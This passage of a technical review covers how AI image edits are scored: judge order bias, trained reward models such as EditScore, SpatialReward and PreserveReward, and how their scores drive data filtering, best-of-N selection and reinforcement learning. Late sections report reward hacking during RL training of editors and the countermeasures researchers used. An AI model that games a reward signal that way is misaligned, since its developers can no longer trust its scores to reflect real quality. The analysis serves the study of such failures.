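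This result does not depend on any argument about stickers, because the pictures and the wording of the prompt stayed the same. It also shows that a judge can be consistent and wrong, since Qwen3-VL-32B almost always repeats its answer, but nearly half of its answers depend on which picture comes first.

Some evaluators, such as GEditBench v2, randomise the order in which the judge sees the two edits. This prevents any one editor from always benefiting from its position, but each individual decision remains unreliable. A stricter rule is to ask the judge in both orders and keep a winner only if the answers match.

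| Judge | Accuracy with one order | Pairs with a winner in both orders | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.8% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.5% | 76.7% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| VIEScore on GPT-4o | 72.6% | 63.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49.9% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

For four judges, the remaining decisions were more accurate. But the rule discards difficult pairs without resolving them, and these may well include the close choices between a slight under-edit and a slight over-edit that an evaluator most needs to settle. The rule removed more than two thirds of Qwen3.5-Plus's pairs, and its accuracy on the rest was lower, at 36.7%. Since ties are excluded, this means it usually preferred the output people had rejected, even when the order made no difference.

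Scoring each output separately avoids the order effect and needs no second comparison, but it brings back ties, especially on preservation. A judge that misses the altered face in D may give C and D the same preservation score.

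## Reward models trained to score edits

Training can correct some of these mistakes. Developers usually start with a small vision-language model and train it on edits with existing scores or rankings. The resulting reward model takes much less compute to run than a large judge.

### Learning from pairs or from marks

Let $R(y)$ be the score that the model gives an output $y$ for a particular source and instruction. In pairwise training, the model sees an output $y_w$ that people preferred and an output $y_l$ that they rejected. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

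$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ gives the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred output wins, using the same formula as arenas but on a different scale. If the model scores the correct red car (C) at 2 and the version with the altered face and street (D) at 1, it predicts a 73% chance that people prefer C, and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores raises the loss to 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a model can learn that C beats D without learning whether either is good.

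In pointwise training, each output has its own mark $m$, and the loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \big(R(y) - m\big)^2.$$

The score is often an average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, a model that assigns 60% to a mark of 4 and 40% to a mark of 3 returns 3.6. Fractional scores make ties rare.

In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the two targets by training two reward models with the same architecture, one on marks from 1 to 5 (pointwise) and the other on pairs. Both models judged the look of pictures generated from text, and the team used each to train an image generator. The pointwise model led to finer texture and fewer artefacts, so the team adopted pointwise training for its editing rewards too.

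Their evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures, none of which shows an edit. The labels also differed in criteria as well as format. Raters who gave scores considered only quality and fidelity, while raters who compared pairs had to put the match with the prompt first and texture third. Some pairwise labels may therefore have favoured the picture with worse texture, although Xu and colleagues expected few such cases.

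Wu and colleagues found the opposite for edits. On GenAI-Bench, an older set of human comparisons, their pairwise version of EditReward agreed with people 64.0% of the time and their pointwise version 49.6%. Both findings can be true, because one is about agreement with people and the other is about what a generator produced after training. The gap may also depend on the test, since *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* lists averages of 56.0% for a pointwise EditReward and 55.6% for a pairwise one.

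### Better labels and a scoring head

EditReward attributes the weakness of earlier scorers to their labels, which came from crowd workers who disagreed or from proprietary judges. It was trained on the 200,000 expert preference pairs instead.

EditReward scores edits without writing an explanation. A vision-language model processes the source, instruction and output, and a small network called the scoring head takes the model's internal representation as input. The head predicts a mean score and a variance for each of two dimensions, instruction following and visual quality. A large variance indicates uncertainty and makes the prediction of which output people would prefer less confident. The overall score is the average of the two means.

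Some pairs tie overall because one output follows the instruction better and the other looks better. Wu and colleagues put such a pair into the training data twice, with opposite winners. They describe this as a way to teach the model about trade-offs. With the basic pairwise loss, the two copies contribute $-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the difference in scores. This sum is smallest at $d = 0$, so the loss pushes the model to score the two outputs equally.

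The best version agreed with people on 65.7% of GenAI-Bench, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5 and about 26% for guessing. On AURORA-Bench, another older benchmark, it scored 63.6% and GPT-5 scored 47.3%. On the harder benchmark that Wu and colleagues built, it scored 38.4%, barely ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 38.0%.

Like the ratings it learned from, EditReward has no separate score for preservation. Raters did have to lower the instruction mark for unrequested changes, so Long and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that EditReward's labels completely neglect consistency with the source. Resolution is a more practical limit. Wu and colleagues shrink every training picture to fit 448 by 448 pixels. If the passer-by's face fills 1% of a square photograph, it is then about 45 pixels across, and a subtle change to it may be hard to see.

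### Reasons before a score, and repeated runs

EditScore, by Luo and colleagues, answers their adapted VIEScore questions in text, explaining what the images show before giving scores. They produced the training labels by asking GPT-4.1 the same questions about the outputs of several editing models. They dropped requests that no model had carried out successfully or on which all the outputs scored about the same.

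Having the 7-billion-parameter model write an explanation before giving a score raised its accuracy on overall quality from 62.1% to 65.9%. Most of the remaining improvement came from running the model more than once. Each run produces a different explanation and sometimes a different score, and EditScore can average the scores from four runs.

| Model | Preservation, one run | Preservation, four runs | Overall, one run | Overall, four runs |
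|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 72.0% | 65.9% | 72.7% |
| EditScore-32B | 55.6% | 70.4% | 68.0% | 73.3% |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 76.3% |

Luo and colleagues attribute the gain to the different perspective each run offers. Averaging four marks also halves any error that is independent from run to run, and it breaks ties, since the average can fall between whole numbers. Breaking ties may be why preservation, where ties are likely and count as errors, improved by 13 to 15 points while overall quality improved by 5 to 7.

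The average of four runs of the smallest model was more accurate than one run of the 32-billion-parameter model. The four runs were also faster, because they share the work of reading the pictures. Averaging does not help when the model misses a change every time.

### Making the model look at both pictures

Two designs try to stop a scorer from overlooking changes. Zhao and colleagues, who observed that models describe differences better than they judge them, built this into the labels for their reward model, FIRM-Edit-8B:

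1. A vision-language model compares the source and the output and lists the differences, both obvious and small.
2. A judge receives this list along with the pictures and the instruction, and marks execution and preservation from 1 to 5.
3. Qwen3-VL-8B learns from 370,000 examples produced this way.

Public editing datasets contain few bad edits, so Zhao and colleagues created some by rewriting the instructions. For example, if an editor correctly turned a car red and the new instruction is "add a dog", the dog is missing and the red paint is an unrequested change. Such examples cover gross failures, but they probably teach a model little about subtle ones, such as a slightly altered face.

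On FIRM-Bench, training reduced the average error from 1.12 marks to 0.73 on preservation and from 0.66 to 0.53 on execution. Gemini 3 Pro was still better on preservation.

SpatialReward, by Long and colleagues, locates the edit before judging it. It predicts boxes around the edited objects, writes an explanation that refers to the boxes, checks the rest of the scene, and then scores execution and preservation. For "make the car red", it would draw a box around the car and compare that area in both pictures. The passer-by is outside the box, so the model could detect his altered face only when it checks the rest of the scene.

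Long and colleagues designed the boxes to correct what they call attention collapse. When a vision-language model produces a word, it assigns a weight $a_i$, called attention, to each patch of the input images. The entropy of these weights, $H = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$, is high when the weight is spread widely and low when a few patches receive nearly all of it. Long and colleagues measured this entropy on 776 edits.

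| Measure | Baseline without boxes | SpatialReward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on the source picture | 2.88 | 5.71 |
| Gap between source and output entropy | 3.48 | 1.16 |
| Concentration of attention on the source | 0.84 | 0.37 |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.88 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 18 patches, and 5.71 to about 300. The baseline's attention was therefore concentrated on very little of the source, which fits the claim that it judged almost only the output. However, a wide spread of attention doesn't prove that a model compares the right places.

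On overall quality in Luo's benchmark, a version without boxes reached 74.3% accuracy. Adding boxes raised this to 76.1%, and referring to them in the explanation raised it to 77.8%. A final round of reinforcement learning, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash rewarded consistent explanations on 7,000 hard examples, brought it to 80.3%. The comparable EditScore model scored 69.0% in one run. Of the 11.3-point difference, adding the boxes and referring to them account for 3.5 points and the final round for 2.5. The version without boxes already led by the other 5.3 points, probably because of better training data and other differences.

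The formula for combining scores also affects accuracy. SpatialReward combines execution and preservation as a weighted sum, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and then takes $SC^{0.8} \times PQ^{0.2}$. Replacing this with VIEScore's minimum lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 77.4%. However, with the weighted sum, an unchanged copy with full marks for preservation and perceptual quality would score 12 out of 25, compared with 0 under VIEScore.

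### Checking one requirement at a time

A scorer can detect every difference and still weigh them badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, argue that a single overall score lets a model skip some of the requirements. Their reward model checks each principle in a list written for the particular source and instruction, then gives a score. The principles cover what to keep, what to change, and what counts as acceptable quality. For the street photograph, the list might include "the passer-by's face is the same" and "the car's bodywork is red".

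Guo and colleagues call their framework Edit-R1, a name Zongjian Li and colleagues (2025) also use for the training framework in UniWorld-V2. The UniWorld-V2 framework has no trained reward model. According to Zhao and colleagues, it takes its reward from the probabilities that a general vision-language model gives to possible answers.

In the first stage of Guo and colleagues' method, the general model Seed-1.5-VL writes the principles for 200,000 requests. Other models produce explanations and scores for the edits, Seed-1.5-VL rechecks them principle by principle, and the reward model learns from the most accurate explanation. After this stage, the reward model still misjudged the degree of edits. For example, it approved an under-edit by accepting that an object had moved "to the left of the figure" when it had barely moved.

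The second stage uses about 10,000 human preference pairs to correct such mistakes. People compared two edits, but the model explains and scores one edit at a time, so Guo and colleagues have it score each edit several times. An explanation of the preferred edit receives a reward equal to the share of the rejected edit's scores that its score exceeds. An explanation of the rejected edit receives a reward equal to the share of the preferred edit's scores that its score stays below.

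Suppose three runs give the preferred edit 8, 6 and 5, and three runs give the rejected edit 7, 4 and 4. The rewards are 1, 2/3 and 2/3 for the first group, and 1/3, 1 and 1 for the second. Training compares each reward with the average of its group, which is 7/9 in both. The run that gave the rejected edit a 7 falls furthest below average, at −4/9, so training makes explanations like that run's less likely.

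On Guo and colleagues' own test, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to explain its scores without principles reached 68.9%. Principles raised its score to 75.4%, and the human pairs raised it to 82.2%. Seed-1.5-VL scored 79.3% on the same test. On overall quality in Luo's benchmark, the human pairs raised accuracy from 73.3% to 78.2%.

### A close-up teacher and a whole-scene teacher

Guo and colleagues' model still has to detect that the face has changed before it can mark the principle as broken. PreserveReward, which scores only preservation, learns to detect such details from close-ups. Li and colleagues train it with two teachers, which are slowly updated copies of the reward model that receive extra pictures. The close-up teacher receives matching crops from the source and the output. The whole-scene teacher receives the same crops plus both full pictures, so it can also assess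 whether a change makes sense in context. In the red car example, the new reflection might look like damage in a crop of the road, but the full picture shows that it comes from the car.

During training, the student receives only the full images and writes an explanation. Both teachers predict each next word of that explanation from their own inputs, and the student learns to match their predictions. It also learns from a reference score for each edit. After training, the student runs without the crops.

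A teacher with better pictures can still give a bad score, so Li and colleagues calibrate the scores first. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that a teacher gives to mark $s$, from 0 to 25, and let $m$ be the reference mark. The teacher's expected error is $\sum_s q(s)\,d(s)$, where $d(s) = \left(\frac{s-m}{25}\right)^2$. An error of up to 0.01, equivalent to being 2.5 marks out, is acceptable. If the error is larger, the calibrated probabilities are

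$$q^*(s) \propto q(s)\,e^{-\lambda d(s)},$$

with $\lambda$ just large enough to bring the error down to 0.01. This is the smallest change to the teacher's probabilities, measured by KL divergence, that meets the limit. Suppose the reference mark is 10 and a teacher gives equal probability to 10 and 20. Its expected error is 0.08. Calibration reduces the probability of 20 from 50% to 6.25% and raises that of 10 to 93.75%.

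The teacher models' training signals may also conflict with the reference scores. For each batch of examples, the training program therefore uses only the signal that would reduce the student model's scoring error more. If both would increase the error, it uses neither.

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on the preservation pairs in Luo's benchmark.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 39.8% |
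| Reference marks only | 67.3% |
| Marks and close-up teacher | 72.4% |
| Marks and whole-scene teacher | 73.5% |
| Both teachers, no calibration | 74.2% |
| Both teachers, no choice between them | 75.9% |
| Complete PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% |

Training on reference marks alone produced 27.5 of the 40.8 points gained, though some of that gain may come from fewer ties. The teachers, the calibration and the choice between teachers added the other 13.3 points. With only 890 pairs, the difference between the two single-teacher versions could easily be chance, but the 6.4-point loss without calibration is less likely to be.

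### Results on shared tests

Li and colleagues also compared PreserveReward with other trained models on preservation. The table includes two reward models, RationalRewards and UnifiedReward, that cover image generation as well as editing.

| Reward model | Luo's benchmark | EditReward-Compass | EBench-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 53.2% | 64.4% |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6% | 58.2% | 64.2% |
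| FIRM-Edit-8B | 53.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| RationalRewards-8B-Edit | 65.4% | 61.1% | 59.6% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-9B | 59.0% | 54.5% | 66.8% |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 84.6% | 80.7% |

The larger PreserveReward also beat every general model that Li and colleagues tested, and the smaller one came close to GPT-6.1-Sol on all three tests.

The table makes PreserveReward's lead over some older models look larger than it is. The EditScore figures on Luo's benchmark match EditScore's results from a single run. With four runs, the two EditScore models reach 72.0% and 73.5%, which cuts the smaller PreserveReward's lead from more than 20 points to between 7 and 9. FIRM-Edit-8B has low errors on its own benchmark but does little better than guessing on this one. It scores edits only from 1 to 5, so ties may lower its accuracy.

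EditReward-Compass, the half of *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* that tests scorers, imitates the conditions of reinforcement learning, where a reward model has to choose between outputs that one editor made for the same request. Most earlier tests compare outputs from different editors, and these often differ in obvious ways. The researchers instead added randomness to the sampling of six editors, or ten for tasks that need knowledge or reasoning, and collected pairs from the same editor. Three annotators selected candidate pairs, and five others all had to agree before a pair entered the set of 2,251.

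| Scorer | Execution | Preservation | Perceptual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 21.7% | 31.5% |
| EditScore, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 41.6% | 58.9% |
| EditReward, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.2% | – | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 25.4% | 34.5% |
| EditScore, trained from Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning | 79.6% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
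| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 60.0% | 44.6% |

Training helped most where the general models were weakest. EditScore's training doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on preservation but hardly changed its accuracy on execution. The researchers conclude that recent general models outperform the trained ones. This is true of the averages, which depend mostly on execution, but EditReward had the highest score on perceptual quality. EditReward's average also isn't comparable with the others because it leaves out preservation.

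The two papers report different preservation scores for the same models on EditReward-Compass. Li and colleagues report 53.2% for EditScore-7B and 73.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the benchmark's own paper reports 41.6% and 60.0%. Different prompts or rules for ties could explain this. Either table can be used to rank the scorers it includes, but combining the two would be misleading.

### Which tests are familiar to which models

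A reward model usually does better on edits that resemble its training data, and most of these models have been evaluated on at least one test with such edits.

| Test | Reward models with similar training data |
|---|---|
| Luo's EditReward-Bench | EditScore, PreserveReward, SpatialReward, probably EditReward |
| Wu's EditReward-Bench | EditReward, SpatialReward |
| MER-Bench | SpatialReward |
| Guo's own test | Guo and colleagues' model |
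| EBench-18K | Possibly PreserveReward |
| EditReward-Compass | None of the six designs above |

Luo's benchmark is connected to the training data of more reward models than any other benchmark. PreserveReward took 10,000 of its 12,231 training examples from EditScore's data, and SpatialReward took 100,000 of its 260,000. EditReward's training requests came partly from GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit-Bench, which Luo and colleagues also used to build their benchmark, so some requests may appear in both EditReward's training data and Luo's benchmark. Wu and colleagues checked for overlap with the three older benchmarks they used, but that check did not cover Luo's.

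Li and colleagues describe EditReward-Compass and EBench-18K as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. That description is more convincing for EditReward-Compass than for EBench-18K. PreserveReward's other 2,231 training examples came from EditHF-1M, whose lead authors also created EBench-18K, so the two datasets may have been rated in similar ways. PreserveReward-27B scored 84.6% on EditReward-Compass, almost the same as on Luo's benchmark, which is good evidence that it learned more than the quirks of EditScore's data.

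### Errors passed on by the labels

A scorer can also learn the mistakes in its training labels. Most of these labels came from general-purpose models, several of them proprietary. GPT-4.1 scored the edits for EditScore. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored those for SpatialReward, including 100,000 edits from EditReward's data whose human scores Long and colleagues discarded as too coarse. Guo and colleagues used Seed-1.5-VL to select explanations.

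Training on many examples can average out a labeller's random errors, but not systematic ones such as regularly missing altered faces. SpatialReward, which learned largely from GPT-5, is about as accurate as GPT-5 on the preservation pairs in Luo's benchmark (67.2% against 66.9%).

PreserveReward's calibration may even strengthen an error inherited from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 missed an altered face and gave the edit full marks for preservation, but a close-up teacher detected the change and gave a low mark, calibration would pull the teacher's score towards GPT-4.1's.

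A more accurate labeller doesn't necessarily produce a better reward model. Luo and colleagues trained two versions of EditScore on the same edits, one with labels from GPT-4.1 and the other with labels from GPT-5. GPT-5 was five points more accurate as a judge of overall quality, but the two reward models scored 63.7% and 63.8%.

Human comparisons helped more in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Training on 10,000 compared pairs, less than 1% as much data as the first stage used, raised the reward model from below Seed-1.5-VL to above it. But the annotators mainly judged whether the edit followed the instruction and how good the picture looked. The gain may therefore be weak evidence that the model got better at judging preservation, which is where the general models that supply the labels are weakest.

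## Using the scores to improve an editor

A score can serve as an extra input to an editor, a filter on its training data, a way to choose among its finished outputs, or the reward in reinforcement learning. These uses are listed in order of increasing optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the procedure searches for outputs that score well. More pressure can bring larger gains, but it also makes the scorer's mistakes more harmful.

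### Telling the editor how good each example is

HIVE, an early system, trained a reward model on human feedback and added the model's score to the text instruction. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Reward as Condition for Instruction-based Image Editing* that a single number doesn't show whether an example failed on execution or on preservation, and that the CLIP text encoder that processes the instruction is not sensitive to numbers.

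Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o score 20,000 of InstructPix2Pix's training examples from 0 to 5 on execution, preservation and quality, and describe any faults. More than half of the examples scored below 5 on each criterion. In one example, the target image should have green glasses, but the frames are the wrong colour and the clothes and background have changed. GPT-4o gave it 1 for execution, 2 for preservation and 5 for quality.

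Instead of discarding such examples, Gu and colleagues give the editor the scores and descriptions during training, so that it learns what an output with those scores looks like. When someone uses the editor, the program sets all three scores to 5 and replaces the descriptions with statements that there are no faults. The researchers report gains on all three qualities with InstructPix2Pix and SmartEdit. They checked GPT-4o's results against human ratings, which matters because GPT-4o also produced the training scores.

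The pressure is weak because the editor still only imitates its examples. Asking for three 5s steers it towards the examples GPT-4o scored highest, including any in which GPT-4o missed an altered face.

### Filtering the training data

Wu and colleagues used EditReward to score the 46,000 examples in the public dataset ShareGPT-4o-Image, which took about three GPU-hours. They then trained an open editor, Step1X-Edit, on either the whole set or only its highest-scoring part. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 on GEdit-Bench, a set of editing requests in English and Chinese.

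| Training data | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.44 | 6.98 |
| All 46,000 examples | 6.78 | 6.58 |
| Best 30,000 | 6.96 | 6.89 |
| Best 20,000 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| Best 10,000 | 6.94 | 6.99 |

In English, the best 20,000 examples improved the editor almost twice as much as the full set did. In Chinese, the full set made the editor worse, while the best 20,000 barely changed it.

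Wu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data matters more than the quantity. That is plausible, but the experiment lacks a control group of 20,000 examples chosen at random. Since training on the full set hurt the editor's results in Chinese, training on less of it might have helped even without selection. The scores from the three filtered sets differ by at most 0.15 points, which could be chance.

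The English gain came entirely from semantic consistency, which rose from 7.13 to 7.85, while perceptual quality fell from 7.00 to 6.93. Semantic consistency covers both execution and preservation, so it is unclear whether the filter mainly removed under-edits or over-edits.

### Picking the best of several outputs

A scorer can also help an editor without further training. Luo and colleagues had three editors produce several outputs for each request in GEdit-Bench and kept the one with the highest EditScore. OmniGen2, an open editor, gained the most and Qwen-Image-Edit the least, which they attribute to the extra training Qwen-Image-Edit had already received. Averaging four runs of EditScore led to better choices than using a single run.

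If an editor produces a good output with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt has a probability $p = 10\%$ of being good, eight attempts include a good output 57% of the time, but this falls to less than 1% when $p = 0.1\%$. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* that selection in general works only if the model already produces good outputs often enough, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model.

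The formula also applies to outputs that the scorer overrates. Suppose 1% of outputs resemble D, the red car with the altered face and re-lit street, and the scorer wrongly ranks them first. One of them would be chosen on 4% of requests with four attempts, and on 63% with a hundred. Choosing among $N$ outputs does limit the damage, because it can make any particular output at most $N$ times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

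### One step of reinforcement learning

Selection requires $N$ edits for every request. Reinforcement learning instead puts the extra work into training, so the finished editor needs only one attempt. Luo and colleagues trained OmniGen2 with Flow-GRPO, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for flow-matching models. Each training step works as follows:

1. The editor makes 12 outputs for each of 24 requests. Ordinary sampling is random only in its starting noise, so the algorithm adds fresh noise at each of the 20 sampling steps. It can then calculate how probable each step was.
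2. EditScore scores all 288 outputs. This takes about 18 seconds on eight GPUs, roughly a fifth of the training step.
3. The algorithm compares each score $R_i$ with the others for the same request and computes an advantage.
4. It adjusts the editor so that the sampling steps behind high-scoring outputs become more likely and those behind low-scoring outputs become less likely.

If the scores for one request have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

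$$\hat{A}_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma.$$

The update then increases the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the new probability of a sampling step divided by its old probability. The clipping removes the incentive to move a probability far in one update, and a separate penalty discourages the editor from drifting away from its original behaviour.

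The table applies the advantage formula to the four street photographs, using the VIEScore results from the earlier example. The last two columns cover the case where the scorer misses the damage in D.

| Output | Accurate score | Advantage | Score if D's damage is missed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged copy | 0 | −1.61 | 0 | −1.62 |
| B, faintly red car | 6 | +0.23 | 6 | −0.03 |
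| C, red car and reflection | 9 | +1.15 | 9 | +0.76 |
| D, red car, altered face and street | 6 | +0.23 | 9.5 | +0.89 |

With accurate scores, C gets the largest advantage. B and D also get small positive advantages, but only because the unchanged copy lowers the average. If the scorer misses the altered face, training favours D most.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and difficult requests on the same scale, but it also magnifies small differences. In a group of two, scores of 8.9 and 9.0 give advantages of −1 and +1, just as scores of 0 and 9 would. When the outputs are almost equally good, random scoring errors can determine the direction of the update. This may be one reason averaging four EditScore runs led to faster training and a better final editor.

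### How DiffusionNFT differs

DiffusionNFT, another algorithm for reinforcement learning, doesn't need the probability of each sampling step, so the editor can sample in its usual way. As Xu and colleagues describe it in their report on Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, the algorithm first turns the advantage into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{clip}(\hat{A},\,-A_{\max},\,A_{\max})}{2A_{\max}}.$$

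If $A_{\max} = 2$, the accurate scores in the table give C a weight of 0.79 and the unchanged copy a weight of 0.10.

The algorithm then mixes the finished output $x$ with fresh noise $\varepsilon$, as in ordinary flow matching, where the correct direction is $v = \varepsilon - x$. Let $v_\theta$ be the direction that the network in training predicts, and $v_{\text{old}}$ the prediction of the network that made the output. The loss is

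$$w\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-w)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2,$$

with $v^+ = \beta v_\theta + (1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}$ and $v^- = (1+\beta)v_{\text{old}} - \beta v_\theta$. The two predictions lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the old one, and $\beta$ sets how far away they are. Expanding the squares shows that, for one output considered alone, the loss is smallest when

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2w-1}{\beta}\,(v - v_{\text{old}}).$$

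Training makes the network more likely to reproduce an above-average output and less likely to reproduce a below-average one. An average output ($w = 0.5$) leaves the network unchanged. GRPO trains on the steps the editor took to produce the output, whereas DiffusionNFT trains on newly noised copies of the output.

### EditScore and weaker judges

Luo and colleagues trained OmniGen2 with several different scorers and compared the resulting editors on the English part of GEdit-Bench.

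| Scorer used in training | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 |
| EditScore-7B, four runs | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 |
| EditScore from Qwen3-VL-8B, four runs | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 |

The smallest general judge made the editor slightly worse overall, mainly by lowering perceptual quality. The 72-billion-parameter judge improved it by 0.14 points. Luo and colleagues say even this judge failed to provide an effective learning signal, and they observed unstable training. The final score suggests the signal was weak rather than useless. Both judges date from 2025, and the best open models have since become much more accurate at judging preservation, so newer judges might do better.

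Training with EditScore raised the overall score by 0.40 or 0.61 points, depending on the version. However, GPT-4.1 both labelled EditScore's training data and graded the benchmark, so some of this gain may reflect GPT-4.1's scoring biases. A further test on EmuEdit used embeddings instead of GPT-4.1. After training with EditScore-7B, CLIP image similarity rose from 0.876 to 0.900 and DINO similarity from 0.822 to 0.870, while CLIP text similarity barely changed (0.309 to 0.310). If the image measures compare the output with the source, as is usual on this benchmark, the editor either preserved more of the source or made slightly weaker edits.

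The training algorithm mattered about as much as the scorer. With the same EditScore-7B reward, a variant called TempFlow-GRPO, which gives more weight to the noisier sampling steps, reached 7.21 instead of 6.68. Changing the group size from 12 to 16, with fewer requests to keep compute constant, lowered the 7.21 to 6.90. Differences of a few tenths between papers may therefore have little to do with their reward models.

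Luo and colleagues also trained OmniGen2 with two nearly equally accurate versions of EditScore, one trained on labels from GPT-4.1 and the other on labels from GPT-5. The editor trained with the GPT-4.1 version did slightly better when graded by either GPT-4.1 (6.38 against 6.29) or GPT-5 (5.83 against 5.77). They attribute this to the wider spread of that version's scores. But GRPO divides by the spread within each group, so stretching all the scores would make almost no difference. A wider spread should help only if it increases the gap between good and bad outputs relative to the scorer's random error. The differences are also small enough that another pair of training runs might reverse them.

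### SpatialReward's larger gain

Long and colleagues raised OmniGen2's GEdit-Bench score from 6.42 to 7.32 by training it with SpatialReward. They describe this 0.90-point gain as double the 0.45 achieved with GPT-4.1 as the scorer. But the GPT-4.1 figure comes from Luo's experiments, where the untrained editor started at 6.28, so this was not a direct comparison.

Long and colleagues trained OmniGen2 in their own setup with EditReward, the strongest rival they tested directly, and it gained 0.77 points, 0.13 less than with SpatialReward. On a second benchmark, ImgEdit-Bench, training with SpatialReward added 0.28 points and training with GPT-4.1 added 0.26, again in separate experiments. Combining the scores by taking their minimum, instead of using SpatialReward's weighted formula, reduced the final GEdit-Bench score from 7.32 to 7.12.

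Gains seem to shrink when the editor is already good. With UniRef-Image-Edit, a stronger editor, SpatialReward raised the GEdit-Bench score only from 7.46 to 7.56. Semantic consistency improved by 0.21 points, but perceptual quality fell by 0.02.

Long and colleagues trained OmniGen2 for 1,000 steps but kept the version from step 800 because later versions showed reward hacking. They inspected the pictures as well as the reward curve. The curve alone is a poor guide to when to stop, since hacking can raise it too.

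### Training a commercial editor

Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, which Alibaba's Qwen team described in June 2026, applies these methods to a large commercial model that both generates and edits images. For editing, Xu and colleagues combine a reward for following the instruction with one from a face-identity scorer. They also mention a visual-consistency reward for the overall structure, but they do not say how much weight it had. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also lists this reward.

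They normalise each reward separately before adding them:

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Here $R_{k,i}$ is the score that reward $k$ gives output $i$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation within the group, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Suppose one output scores 5 out of 5 for execution and 0.5 out of 1 for the face, and another scores 4 and 0.9. Adding the raw scores favours the first output, 5.5 to 4.9, mainly because execution has the larger scale. If each reward is normalised separately and the weights are equal, the two outputs tie.

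This prevents a reward from dominating because of its units, but it can exaggerate a reward that barely varies. If every output preserves the face almost perfectly, tiny differences in the face scores count as much as large differences in execution.

The team also filters the requests before training. The original model makes several outputs for each request, and the team keeps the request only if the gap between the highest and lowest reward exceeds a threshold, because the model can learn little from outputs that score about the same. The filter may also remove requests where the outputs differ in ways the reward models can't detect, such as a subtly altered number plate.

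Sampling takes 40 steps, and training on all of them led to reward hacking within a few iterations. Xu and colleagues therefore train on selected steps, mostly noisy ones, which determine the layout and broad content. In the street photograph, these steps would largely determine where the car is and whether it is red, while later ones refine the paintwork and skin. Training mostly on noisy steps makes it harder for the editor to exploit the reward through fine texture, though Xu and colleagues claim only that it slows hacking. It probably also gives the editor less direct training in preserving fine detail.

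Guidance strengthens the influence of the instruction, but using it for both sampling and the training update eventually produced incoherent pictures. Without it in either, rewards rose but the model gradually lost artistic styles and knowledge of well-known people. The team settled on using guidance only to sample the outputs for scoring.

Finally, Xu and colleagues train one model for generation and another for editing, then train a single student model to match whichever teacher fits the request. The student generates its own images, and at each sampling step it learns to predict the same direction as that teacher. In the examples they show, training one model on both tasks at once produced more altered faces and incomplete edits than this method did.

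The model's rating in an image-editing arena rose from 1256 to 1349. By the Elo formula, voters should prefer the new version to the old one in about 63% of direct comparisons. The increase is good evidence that the whole procedure made the editor more popular, but it covers the final student training as well as reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence of better preservation, because arena rankings seem to depend mostly on execution.

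### Training with text-to-image rewards

All of these training runs need a scorer that can compare an output with its source. Lever-Edit, which Ma and colleagues introduced in August 2026, doesn't need one. It uses their captioner to describe the desired picture and rewards outputs that match the description. This lets developers train editors with the many existing text-to-image rewards, including those for realism and legible text.

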